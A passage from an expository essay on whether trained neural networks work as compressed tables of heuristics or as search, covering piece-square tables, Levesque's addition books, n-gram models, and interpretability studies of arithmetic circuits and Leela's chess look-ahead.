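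A short calculation supports the admission. There are at most $2^s$ programs that are $s$ bits long, so they can produce at most $2^s$ different plans, however long each program runs. With 20 sensors and one actuator, nearly every plan needs a program of about a million bits, whether the program looks up its answers or searches for them. Extra computing time doesn't help with an arbitrary function, because the function has no structure that a program could use to work out the answers. The count therefore gives no reason to prefer search to stored rules.

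Even a structured function with a short description may take too long to compute. The rules of chess fit on a page, and Shannon's search procedure would turn them into perfect play if it could run to the end of every game, so perfect chess has a very short description. But the procedure would take impossibly long, and nobody knows a small circuit that gives the same answers quickly. Chapman pointed out that real tasks aren't arbitrary, which removes an obstacle to small, fast policies but doesn't guarantee that every structured task has one.

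Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000), in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, showed that some structured tasks very probably don't. They thought both sides had been ingenious but had not settled the question rigorously. Their proof turned a well-known hard problem into a planning task. The problem is to decide whether $k$ variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition has the form "$x$ is true, or $y$ is false, or $z$ is true".

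There are at most $8k^3$ such conditions, so one planning task can include them all. The machine sets each variable once and ticks off the conditions that its choices satisfy. Conditions that aren't on the list start out ticked. The goal is to have every condition ticked. The machine can reach it only if the list has a solution, and it never needs more than $8k^3 + 2k$ steps. A universal plan that was both small and quick to consult would therefore solve every list of that size quickly. Jonsson and colleagues point out that this would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes of increasingly hard problems that most computer scientists believe are distinct.

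Dropping either requirement makes the task easy. An enormous decision tree can hold an answer for every situation and still be quick to consult. A small program can search for the shortest solution again at every step, if slow responses are acceptable. This trade-off is a precise version of the one Schoppers described.

The theorem covers families of problems whose size grows without limit, and it requires a plan that always succeeds when success is possible. It therefore sets no limit on how well a network of a given size can play on an 8×8 board, especially if the network is allowed some mistakes. But it shows that some short sets of rules are likely to have consequences that no small, fast policy can capture in full, and this supports Ginsberg better than his own count does.

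### Trained networks always compute something that fits

The same count applies to the DeepMind network. Its parameters have at most $2^{8.6 \text{ billion}}$ possible settings, while there are roughly $2^{2 \times 10^{45}}$ ways to assign a move to every legal chess position, so the network can represent almost none of these policies.

But training never has to fit a policy chosen at random from that list. It adjusts the parameters, and any values they take produce a policy the network can represent. Even a network that plays badly or has never been trained computes a function with a far shorter description than its full table. Having structure in this sense therefore doesn't show that training worked.

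The counting argument is more informative when a network's answers are also good. If the network does well across a range of inputs too large for it to store separately, the good answers must have regularities, and the network must have captured enough of them to perform as it does. Random answers have no regularities, so networks trained on them stop improving once their capacity is full. The chess network's success is therefore also evidence about chess, since it means that 270 million numbers are enough for very strong play.

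The regularities could be rules of thumb, steps of a search or both. Ginsberg found the same ambiguity in a robot design by Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling, which had a perception component and an action component. The action component could be a simple universal plan. But the perception component could process the sensor readings in any way, so it could do the planning itself and pass on a signal that amounted to "take action 1 now". The early layers of a network could likewise do the planning for the later ones, and the network would still be a fixed function from inputs to outputs.

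## Compressed tables of heuristics

A table of heuristics can cover far more inputs than it has entries if each entry applies to only part of an input and the entries can be combined. This is the main reply to the argument that a network must be reasoning or searching ahead because the input space is so large. The reply is plainly right about coverage, but how well such a table performs depends on the task.

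### Adding up the parts

Suppose an input has $k$ features, such as the contents of $k$ squares, and each feature can take $m$ values. There are $m^k$ possible inputs. An additive table stores one number for each value of each feature, and scores an input by adding the numbers that apply:

$$f(x_1, \ldots, x_k) = w_1(x_1) + w_2(x_2) + \cdots + w_k(x_k)$$

That takes only $k \cdot m$ numbers. With 20 features of 10 values each, 200 numbers are enough to score $10^{20}$ inputs. One more feature multiplies the number of inputs by ten but adds only ten numbers to the table.

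The capacity argument doesn't apply to this table, because the table has no entry for any whole input. But its small size makes it less flexible, since changing one feature must always change the score by the same amount, whatever the other features are. The table's ability to score every input doesn't show that the scores are good, since a table filled with zeros would also score every input.

### Scoring every chessboard with 768 numbers

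Chess programmers have for decades used additive tables called piece-square tables, in which each number is the value of one kind of piece on one square. The Chessprogramming wiki's *PeSTO's Evaluation Function* gives a complete set by Ronald Friederich. A table has 768 numbers, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece (six per side) on each of the 64 squares. It can score all $13^{64}$ ways to fill a board, about $2 \times 10^{71}$, which include every legal position.

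Friederich used one table for the middlegame and another for the endgame, and his program blends the two scores according to how many knights, bishops, rooks and queens remain. When only kings and pawns are left, the program uses only the endgame table, so the score is easy to work out by hand.

Suppose White has a king on e4 and a pawn on a5, and Black has only a king on h8. The white king is worth 27 on e4. The pawn is worth 94, plus 32 for standing on a5, so White has 153 in total. The black king is worth −43 because the table penalizes a king in the corner. The score is $153 - (-43) = 196$ in White's favour, or about two pawns. White wins this position because the black king is too far away to stop the pawn from becoming a queen.

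If the black king stands on a8 instead, in the pawn's path, the game is a draw. White can't drive the king out of the corner without leaving it no legal move, which is stalemate. But the table gives the king an even worse value on a8 than on h8, so White's score goes up. The next table adds the same two positions with the pawn on the other side of the board.

| White pawn | Black king | Score | Result with correct play |
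|---|---|---|---|
| a5 | h8 | 196 | White wins |
| h5 | a8 | 191 | White wins |
| a5 | a8 | 206 | Draw |
| h5 | h8 | 181 | Draw |

Friederich could not have fixed this by choosing better numbers, because no additive table can rate both wins above both draws. The two wins together use each pawn square and each king square once, and so do the two draws, so any additive table gives the two pairs the same total score, here 387.

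Storing values for combinations of squares removes this particular failure. A table with one number for each pair of a White pawn's square and a black king's square needs only 48 × 64 = 3,072 numbers, since pawns never stand on the first or last rank, and it can mark down both draws. Other judgements depend on three or more pieces. The cost of covering every combination rises quickly:

| Largest pattern | Numbers needed to cover all such patterns |
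|---|---|
| Two squares | 340,704 |
| Three squares | 92 million |
| Four squares | 18 billion |

If each parameter could store one number, the largest DeepMind chess network, with 270 million parameters, would have room for every three-square pattern but not every four-square one. It could still store a selection of much larger patterns, such as the earlier example of a king trapped behind three pawns.

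In his 1997 UC Irvine lecture notes, *Evaluation Functions*, David Eppstein called piece-square tables "pretty stupid in general" because they ignore interactions between moving pieces. He described a partial remedy: the program builds a new table before each search. If the king has castled into a corner, for example, the program gives extra value to pawns close in front of it. But if the king leaves that corner during the search, the program still gives pawns there the extra value.

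Later programmers added terms that examine several pieces at once. A middlegame evaluation function on a University of Vermont page adds scores for pawn formations, threats, the number of squares that pieces can reach, and other features. It is still largely a sum, but some of its terms take a fair amount of computation.

According to the Chessprogramming wiki, piece values and piece-square tables are enough for a program that also searches to play "a semi-decent game of chess". The search finds captures and checkmates that the table misses, so the success of these programs doesn't show that a small additive table could play well alone. A network that reaches grandmaster level without explicit search must contain something much better than a table of 768 numbers.

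### Adding twenty numbers

Chess heuristics only approximate the right answer, but in arithmetic a small table can give exact answers to an enormous number of questions if a procedure uses it repeatedly. The computer scientist Hector Levesque used this fact in *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009) to answer John Searle's Chinese Room argument. Searle imagined a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding a word. Levesque objected that the argument depends on what is in the book, and he chose an arithmetic task for which he could write one.

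Levesque imagines a person who can't add using a book, Book A, to find the sum of twenty 10-digit numbers. The book has a chapter for every possible first number, a section in each chapter for every possible second number, and so on for twenty levels, with the sum given at the last level. It would need $10^{200}$ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the universe, which Levesque put at about $10^{100}$.

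Book B contains a 10 × 10 table of the sums of every pair of digits and a few pages of instructions for adding the columns from right to left. The shorter sum 47 + 85 + 96 is an example.

1. In the right-hand column, the person looks up 7 and 5 and finds 12. The last digit of 12 with 6 gives 8, so the running total is 18.
2. The person writes down 8 and carries 1.
3. In the left-hand column, 1 and 4 give 5, and 5 and 8 give 13. The last digit of 13 with 9 gives 12, so there is another 1 to carry. The table gives 2 for 1 and 1, which makes the running total 22.
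4. The person writes 22 in front of the 8. The answer is 228.

Adding twenty 10-digit numbers with Levesque's instructions takes 600 lookups in a table of 100 entries. He also described books of intermediate size, which treat several digits as one.

| Method | Entries in the table | Lookups for one list |
|---|---|---|
| Book A, whole lists | $10^{200}$ | 1 |
| Book C, pairs of 10-digit numbers | $10^{20}$ | about 20, plus carries |
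| Book D, pairs of 2-digit numbers | 10,000 | a few hundred |
| Book B, pairs of digits | 100 | 600 |
| Binary addition | 4 | a few thousand |

Levesque thinks a person who learned Book B, C or D would be adding, but a person who learned Book A would not. He distinguishes them because Book B needs at most one more page to handle lists of any length and numbers of any size, whereas Book A stops at its last chapter. Table size doesn't decide the matter, since he was willing to count even Book C, with its $10^{20}$ entries. But if the task were only to add two 10-digit numbers, a person with Book C's table could answer in a single lookup, and Levesque would no longer call that adding. The same table can therefore be a verbatim store for one task and a component of an algorithm for another.

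Levesque also argued that no trick could produce these sums. If the table is too big to store, a person has to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and combine the results, and he would call any such procedure addition. The argument is convincing for exact sums, though partly because he defines addition so broadly.

The argument is less convincing for conversation, where a reply only has to be good enough. Suppose someone keeps the first three digits of each number, replaces the rest with zeros, and adds the results. For random lists, the total will be about 0.1 percent too low on average. It will almost never be exactly right, but it would satisfy anyone who accepted an error of one percent. Levesque thought it "ludicrous" that tricks could produce Chinese conversation if they couldn't produce sums, but his comparison relies on the sums being exact, so it doesn't settle how far rules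 of thumb can go.

### Predicting words from shorter and shorter contexts

In language, the equivalent of a piece-square table is an n-gram table, which predicts the next word from the last $n-1$ words. It records how often each sequence occurred in a collection of text, and estimates the probability of word $w$ after context $c$ as

$$P(w \mid c) = \frac{\text{number of times } c \text{ was followed by } w}{\text{number of times } c \text{ occurred}}$$

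A short context loses essential information. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example of a table with $n = 3$ continuing the words "London is the biggest city in". The table can use only "city in", so it may well continue with "India". If the context is long, the table usually has no entry for it, because most long sequences have never occurred before.

The usual solution is to back off to a shorter context. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) describes a version in which the program first looks for the longest context the table allows. If that context never occurred, the program drops the oldest word and tries again, repeating this as needed. If no context is left, it uses the overall frequency of each word. Backing off lets a finite table predict the next word of any text, including texts nobody has written before.

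Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, removed the limit on $n$. They kept the text itself and a sorted index of every position, rather than a table of counts, so that a program could quickly find the longest ending of a prompt that occurs anywhere in the collection. They tested this on human writing after removing documents that overlapped heavily with the test. With 360 billion tokens, the method gave the actual next token a probability above one half in 47 percent of cases, against 29 percent for ordinary tables with $n = 5$. When at least the last 15 tokens of the prompt had a match, the figure was over 75 percent.

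These tables are compressed only compared with a list of all possible texts. Liu and colleagues calculate that a 5-gram table for 1.4 trillion tokens would fill 28 terabytes, about 60 times what a trillion-parameter model could store at the measured rate of 3.6 bits per parameter. The capacity argument therefore also rules out some n-gram tables, though a model could keep the common sequences and discard the rest.

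Mixing in the index's predictions also improved those of neural models, even one with 70 billion parameters. That model had evidently not learned everything in the index.

### How much of a language model an n-gram table can match

The 47 percent measures agreement with human writers. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) instead measured how often such tables agree with a language model. He trained a 160-million-parameter transformer on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and compared its predictions on new stories with the statistics of its training data.

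His rules use up to seven preceding tokens. Each rule keeps some of them, drops others, and replaces the rest with wildcards that match any token. There are 378 such rules. For example, when a sentence began "Roxy loved to", the model's top prediction for the next token was "play". The closest rule matched a full stop, any token, and then "loved to", and also predicted "play".

| Method | Up to 3 tokens of context | Up to 5 | Up to 7 |
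|---|---|---|---|
| Backing off | 48.7% | 54.6% | 56.7% |
| Best rule that keeps the last few tokens | 52.2% | 61.5% | 65.6% |
| Best rule that keeps or drops each token | 53.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| Best of all the rules | 54.3% | 68.8% | 78.0% |

The percentages show how often a method and the model had the same most likely next token. With a slightly different measure of closeness, the best rules matched the model 79 percent of the time, and in a similar experiment on Wikipedia they matched it 68 percent of the time.

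Only the first row describes a table that could make predictions by itself. In the other rows, Nguyen chose the rule for each prediction after comparing all the candidates with the model's prediction. He says explicitly that this describes the predictions but does not explain them. The choice of rule could itself supply much of the information in a prediction. Naming one of 378 rules can convey up to 8.6 bits, while the model needed on average only about 1.6 bits to identify the next token of a new story. A mechanism that picked the right rule in advance might be as complicated as the model itself. The fair figure for an actual table is therefore 57 percent, which had nearly stopped rising as the context grew.

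Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, used one fixed formula for all of a given model's predictions. The formula combines a word's overall frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. They applied it to more than 1,400 saved versions of language models, using sentences that were not in the training data. Early in training, it accounted for 86 to 98 percent of the variation in the probabilities the models gave to words. Later it accounted for less, but still at least half, even in models with 12 billion parameters.

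A perfect predictor of English would also largely agree with n-gram tables, because the tables reflect real English, so this agreement doesn't show that half of what those models do is table lookup. The trend with model size is more informative. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) reports that the correlation with 5-gram scores fell from 0.57 in a model with 70 million parameters to 0.44 in one with 2.8 billion. As models grow, their predictions become harder to infer from short stretches of text.

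The results differ for longer stretches of text. In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) compared the next-token probabilities of models from the same family with the exact frequencies in their training data, using the whole context. He drew equal numbers of strings from groups of different lengths and frequencies, because a random sample would have consisted almost entirely of strings that occur once. The probabilities agreed almost perfectly for 20 percent of the strings but differed widely for many others. Agreement generally increased with model size. Since every string came from the training data, the result is evidence about how models treat familiar text. Izzo notes that such frequencies can't account for sensible predictions on inputs unlike anything in training.

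A better-designed compressed table can do more. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, a full table for sequences of eight would have $2^{104}$ entries, or about $2 \times 10^{31}$. *What's in a Tree?* (Das, Cagnetta and colleagues, 2026) builds predictions from small parts instead. Its "tree-gram" turns each token into a list of numbers, then combines neighbouring lists in layers until a single list predicts the next token. On TinyStories, tree-grams did about as well as the best language models up to a length of roughly eight tokens. At lengths up to 32, deep transformers with the same number of parameters did better, though Das and colleagues say better training might close the gap.

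It is debatable whether a tree-gram is still a table. Its design comes from n-gram statistics, but it has trained layers and processes its input in steps, much like any other neural network.

### Where a table ends and an algorithm begins

A program that returns the square of a whole number's last digit could look up that square in a table with ten entries. The program still works for infinitely many numbers because it first finds the last digit, so all numbers with the same last digit use the same entry.

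A hash function, like the one in the compact chess table described earlier, also sends many inputs to each slot. But its groups are unrelated to the answers, whereas numbers with the same last digit share an answer. A program that groups inputs in a way that matches the answers captures something about its task, and its table can be small because one entry gives the right answer for a whole group.

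Other programs have no table of answers. One might solve $x^3 + x = 30$ by trying 1, 2 and 3 in turn and checking each. This is a simple case of runtime search, because the program can check an answer but has no direct way to calculate one. Real programs usually mix these methods. For example, *The COUNT* (2026) introduces language models that work with an explicit table of n-gram counts.

McDermott's rule is that Block's table of conversations must be exhaustive, with no tricks to shrink it. Suppose a judge says, "My name is Pradeep", and later asks for the name. An exhaustive table needs a separate branch for every name the judge might have given. A programmer would merge the branches and store the name in a memory location, which McDermott regards as ordinary programming.

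He also estimated that a table for an hour of conversation, with about 50 exchanges, would need about $10^{17{,}500}$ nodes. If one such memory location could replace the branches for a choice among 10,000 words in every exchange, the table would shrink by a factor of $10^{200}$ but still have $10^{17{,}300}$ nodes. To make the table small enough to exist, a programmer would have to reuse the same parts throughout the conversation, as Book B reuses its hundred sums. McDermott argues that the program would then no longer be the trivial device that Block described.

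McDermott's rule limits what counts as a "table", but the word can also be used too broadly. In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine that moves along a tape of symbols and follows a small transition table. For each symbol and internal state, the table specifies what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. Three entries are enough to add one to a binary number of any length. The machine starts at the rightmost digit and moves left, changing each 1 to 0, until it reaches a 0 or a blank, where it writes a 1 and stops. For example, 1011 becomes 1100.

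Turing proved that a single fixed table of this kind can carry out any computation if the machine has enough tape and starts with the right symbols on it. Later designs need fewer than 30 entries. Such a machine could run Stockfish, including its search. Saying that a system "only looks things up in a table" therefore doesn't rule out any computation if the system also has memory and can repeat its lookups without limit.

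A single forward pass can't do that, because the number of layers is fixed. A language model that writes out its working and reads it back has memory and repetition, like a person with Book B and a sheet of paper.

### Whether the distinction matters

One view is that tables and algorithms differ only in degree. Levesque's books form a series with no obvious break, and a computer could in principle produce Book A by running Book B on every list and recording the results. McDermott similarly argues that Block's machine might be the product of automatically rewriting a program that models a human mind. If two programs give the same output for every input, no test of their outputs can distinguish them. Someone who cares only about outputs can therefore treat an algorithm as a very good compression of its table.

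The other view starts from the fact that nobody tests every input. Programs that agree on all the tests so far can still differ on the next one, and knowing how they work helps to predict where they will differ. Book A can't handle a list of twenty-one numbers, but a slightly extended Book B can. Printing errors also affect the two books differently. If an error changes 7 + 8 from 15 to 16 in Book B, more than four in five random lists will come out wrong, because almost every list uses that entry at some point. One wrong entry in Book A spoils one list in $10^{200}$.

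Both views are partly right, because no exact point separates a table from an algorithm, but Books A and B differ so much that it is easy to predict how each will behave on new inputs. It is more useful to ask how widely a network reuses each stored part, and what it does with the results, than whether it is a table.

### What would count against a table of heuristics

A critic may object that no finding could refute this reply. Any program smaller than the full list of its answers could count as a compressed table, so whatever researchers discover about a network, someone can say that it is just a better-compressed table than they thought. The objection succeeds if the reply puts no limit on what counts as a compressed table, because the claim then fits every possible program, including one that searches, and we learn nothing about a particular network from it.

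The claim becomes testable once its defender states how large the stored patterns are, how many there are, and how the network combines them. The four pawn endings already provide one test, since a chess network that rates both wins above both draws isn't using an additive piece-square table. This holds even if the network converts its total into a probability of winning, because the conversion doesn't change the order of the positions.

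A similar test works for tables of pairs. An experimenter picks a board and three independent changes to it, such as moving three different pieces. Making every combination of these changes, including none, gives eight boards. If the score is a sum of values for single squares and pairs of squares, the four boards with an even number of changes must have the same total score as the four with an odd number. If a network rated every board in one group above every board in the other, such a table could not produce its ratings.

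The defender can answer each failure by proposing larger patterns, but the number of patterns soon exceeds what the network can store. A full table of four-square patterns already needs 18 billion numbers. From that size on, the defender has to say which patterns the network keeps and why those are enough.

Longer problems provide another test. An adding network that has stored patterns for carries across at most three digits should do well on most sums but fail on 49,999,999 + 1, where the carry runs across seven. A network that gets such sums right at lengths well beyond those in its training probably uses something like Book B's repeated procedure, as far as its layers allow.

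Researchers can also build the proposed table and test it. Nguyen's backing-off table and the tree-grams are such attempts, and both perform worse than the transformers they were compared with. In chess, researchers could fit all 340,704 pair values to the 15.3 billion moves scored by Stockfish and count the puzzles that the resulting player solves. A poor result would rule out only that design, since a table with larger or better-chosen patterns might succeed.

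None of these failures would by itself be evidence of search. To show that a chess network looks ahead, researchers would have to find that it represents positions that could arise after a candidate move, and that changing those representations changes the move it chooses. A store of heuristics, as defined here, does not use representations of future positions to choose a move.

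## Rules of thumb and look-ahead found inside trained networks

Ruling out a verbatim table doesn't show that a network searches ahead, because the network could still be a compressed table of heuristics. A similar count also rules out exhaustive search. There are about $10^{120}$ possible chess games to play out, but a forward pass has a fixed number of steps. The largest DeepMind chess network uses each of its 270 million parameters about once for each of the 79 symbols it processes, with one multiplication and one addition each time, or roughly 40 billion operations per pass. With 30 legal moves at each turn, there are about 22 billion lines of seven moves (counting both sides' moves) and 660 billion lines of eight. Even if the network could examine a line with a single operation, one pass could cover every line to a depth of only seven moves, and the real limit must be far lower.

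The counts rule out only full memorization and exhaustive search. Ruling out exhaustive search doesn't show that the network is just a store of heuristics, because a selective search that follows a few promising lines might fit into a forward pass.

### More layers and added search

Ruoss and colleagues made two comparisons that bear on whether a network looks ahead, without examining its internals. If a network searches step by step across its layers, more layers should allow a deeper search. In one comparison, they trained small networks with different numbers of layers, making those with more layers narrower so that all had the same number of parameters.

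| Layers | Puzzles solved | Stockfish's preferred move chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 40.5% | 44.3% |
| 8 | 79.5% | 60.7% |
| 16 | 81.3% | 61.6% |
| 32 | 79.5% | 61.2% |

The test had 1,000 puzzles, so the differences between 8, 16 and 32 layers could easily be chance. The drop at four layers is too big for that, and may come from one training run that went badly. Depth helps up to about eight layers.

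That fits a search, but it fits heuristics about as well. A rule about a trapped king depends on which squares the enemy rooks guard, and earlier layers have to work that out. The two-layer network is more informative because it solved more than half of the puzzles with very little room for sequential search steps.

In the other comparison, Ruoss and colleagues entered two chess programs, Leela Chess Zero and AlphaZero, in a tournament with and without their searches. Leela Chess Zero, which is open source, combines a neural network with a separate search program. Its network has a policy output, which gives a probability for each legal move, and a value output, which estimates who will win. AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program, works in a similar way.

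| Program | Policy only | Value only | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

A player that uses only the value output tries each legal move and scores the resulting board, so it looks one move ahead.

The external search adds 566 points to the rating of Leela's policy, so the searching version should score about 96 percent against the policy alone. The gain would be very small if the network already contained an equally good search. The network could still contain a shallower one, since a player who looks three moves ahead would also benefit from looking ten ahead. To find out more, researchers have to examine what happens inside the forward pass.

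### Arithmetic with a bag of heuristics

Some of the best evidence for heuristics comes from arithmetic. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four language models, chiefly Llama3-8B, on short problems such as "226 − 68 =" with numbers up to 1,000. The capacity argument can't rule out memorization here. The answers to all 501,501 additions in which both numbers and the sum lie between 0 and 1,000 take about 5 million bits. At the measured rate of 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store them more than 5,000 times over.

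Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching to find the parts of the model that do the arithmetic. They ran the model on one problem and then on another, such as "21 + 17 =". They then repeated the first run, but replaced one component's output with its output from the second run. If this makes the first problem's answer less likely or the second's more likely, the component carries information that the answer depends on.

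A small set of components accounted for 96 percent of the model's performance. Within this set, about 200 neurons in each of the last 16 layers were enough to get the answers right. A neuron here is a single number that a layer computes from its input. The larger this number is, the more strongly the layer promotes certain outputs.

Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it promotes the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when both numbers are odd. Several patterns together can give an answer that no single pattern gives. Suppose one neuron promotes 150 to 180, another promotes numbers ending in 8, and a third promotes 140 to 165. The only number all three promote is 158. Nikankin and colleagues wrote a program to match neurons to such patterns, and it found at least one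 match for 91 percent of the important neurons.

A match shows only that a neuron's activity follows a pattern, so the researchers also tried ablation, which means switching components off. Setting all the neurons for one heuristic to zero reduced accuracy on the problems it applied to by 29 percent on average, from a starting level of 95 percent. Accuracy on other problems fell less. When the researchers instead switched off neurons from every heuristic that applied to a given problem, accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons from heuristics that didn't apply. This is good evidence that the model uses these heuristics, because they predicted which neurons each answer would depend on.

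The model's mistakes also fit this explanation. Problems it got wrong had, on average, more matching neurons than those it got right, but these neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support.

Nikankin and colleagues may have missed some types of heuristic, because they defined the types by looking for patterns that people can recognize. Llama3-8B receives a number such as 226 as one unit, which makes column-by-column addition hard, so a model that reads digits separately might have learned a different method.

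Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, also combines partial rules. When it adds 36 and 59, one set of components estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to look up the last digit of the sum, 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The lookup resembles the table in Levesque's Book B, but the estimate replaces carrying.

The lookup component for 6 and 9 is also active in other settings. In one example, the model had to predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of a journal. The correct year, 1995, depends on when the journal began. When researchers replaced the component for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is a strong test because the replacement changes the answer in a specific, predictable way instead of just making it worse. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described carrying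 the one, so its own account is poor evidence of its method.

Nikankin and colleagues cite a similar finding for the Othello network, which works out the board from a list of moves. Its eight layers can't replay dozens of moves one after another, as a person would. The network seems to rely instead on many rules tied to particular squares. For example, one neuron is active when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to that player, and it doesn't respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct its errors.

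In the second half of the network, 610 neurons almost perfectly detect arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. Switching off such neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only about 1.5 percentage points on average, so the network doesn't depend heavily on any one of them. The network may also contain a more compact method that nobody has found, but its success on the missing quarter of Othello games doesn't require one.

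### A network with room for every answer

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a transformer trained on a much smaller arithmetic task. It could have stored every answer but learned an exact method instead. The task is addition in clock arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are $113^2 = 12{,}769$ problems, and a table of the answers takes about 87,000 bits. The transformer had roughly 226,000 parameters, enough to store the whole table about nine times over at 3.6 bits per parameter.

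Researchers trained a network on 30 percent of the problems. It memorized those first and began to solve the rest only after much more training. By the novelty argument, this rules out simple recall, but it doesn't show what the network was doing. The researchers had to examine the parameters to find that out.

The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. Picture the numbers from 0 to 112 spaced evenly around a circle, about 3.19 degrees apart. Then 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 50 is at 159.3. The angles add up to 477.9 degrees, which is one full turn and 117.9 degrees, exactly where 37 is. The network stores only the sine and cosine of each number's angle, and gets those of the sum from school trigonometry:

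$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x \cos y + \cos x \sin y$$

It then gives each possible answer $c$ a score based on how close its angle is to the angle of the sum. On a single circle, 37 and 38 would get almost the same score, 1 and 0.998. So the network uses several circles at once, and on each the numbers go round a different number of times. If they go round $k$ times, the total score is

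$$\sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

With five circles, where $k$ is 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, the correct answer scores 5 and the number next to it scores about −2.

Nanda and colleagues checked this by removing parts of the network's output. Accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the parts that corresponded to these circles, but not when they removed the others. Some other small networks learn a variant in which they average the positions of the two numbers instead of adding their angles.

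This network stores a little information about each number and none about each pair. It doesn't look ahead either, since the task has no future steps. The small networks that Song and Ye trained on clock division also generalized when they had room to memorize, so this is unlikely to be a fluke of one training run. Nikankin and colleagues note that it is unclear whether large, general-purpose models use such methods, and their own results suggest that at least some of these models do arithmetic quite differently. No one could have predicted these methods from the size of the task or the network.

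### Future moves inside Leela

The best-known evidence of look-ahead comes from Leela's network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network's policy output with the search program turned off. The network, which has 109 million parameters in 15 layers, had learned to imitate the choices of a search, so training would have favored look-ahead if the network was capable of it. Ruoss and colleagues describe the Leela network in their tournament as a different type, but its name and dimensions match, so it is probably the same one.

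Leela's network keeps a separate list of numbers for each square of the board, so researchers can examine or alter what it stores about a particular square, such as h4.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, since a simple rule might solve the others. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. They count moves by both sides, so the rook's move is the third.

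They first used activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that altered Leela's choice but had little effect on the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original board, but replaced its activations for one square with those from the altered board. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land typically reduced the probability of the correct first move, for example from 50 percent to 13 percent. Apart from the altered square and the square where the first move lands, even the most important other square had a much smaller effect. Leela's first move therefore depended on information stored at a square that mattered only later.

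Jenner and colleagues next looked at how this information travels. Each of Leela's attention layers has 24 heads, which move information between squares. One head often passes information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Setting this one connection to zero reduced the probability of the correct move, in more than a tenth of the puzzles, at least as much as a fall from 50 to 18 percent. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had far less effect.

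Leela also has heads that follow the moves of particular pieces, such as rook heads that connect squares along ranks and files. In the example, Jenner and colleagues would block the rook heads from carrying information out of h4, so that the network can't use what a rook there would attack. This kind of intervention had a large effect in 60 percent of the longer puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

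Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for a probe on an untrained copy. This result alone shows only that the information is there, but together with the interventions it is good evidence that Leela represents a later move and uses it to choose the first.

Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they looked at only one line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether Leela compares several, as a search would. Their puzzles are also unusually tactical. In 83 percent of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects are weaker in the rest.

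### Look-ahead or longer patterns

Critics reply that Leela may have learned patterns that span several moves. A stored pattern could combine a knight that can reach g6, a pawn that must capture it and a rook with a clear path to h4. A network using this pattern would need information about h4, just as a network that looks ahead would, and altering that information would change its choice in either case. However, a general look-ahead procedure should work on combinations absent from training, while a pattern has to be learned from many examples.

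One sceptic tested Leela on 1,895 composed chess problems, each with a single winning move. Leela found the right first move in just over half. Longer checkmates should be harder for a player that calculates, but Leela solved them more often than short ones. Its value output gave White an average winning chance of about 40 percent in the mating problems it solved and about 30 percent in those it missed, much lower than a player who had seen the forced checkmate would give.

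This is good evidence that Leela often finds the right move without seeing why it wins. It is weaker evidence against the results of Jenner and colleagues, because they had tried to exclude lucky or natural-looking first moves by removing puzzles that a weaker network could solve. The composed problems may also have been too hard for whatever look-ahead Leela has. Even the sceptic allowed that Leela might combine pattern recognition with occasional look-ahead, and people on both sides think pattern recognition may account for most of its strength.

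Later work suggests that the look-ahead is longer but also more specialized. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though probes for the seventh had low accuracy. In 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play, interfering with the squares involved in one line often made Leela switch to the other, which suggests that it represents more than one line.

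But the mechanism depends heavily on the type of puzzle. The head that Jenner and colleagues found matters most when the opponent recaptures on the square of the first move and the third move lands elsewhere. When all three moves land on different squares, no single head has a strong effect. Cruz also found no significant direct role for the squares of the opponent's moves, although probes could detect some information about them. Leela seems to use a set of look-ahead routines for particular kinds of tactics. It is probably not running a uniform search like the one Shannon described, because that search depends on the opponent's best reply.

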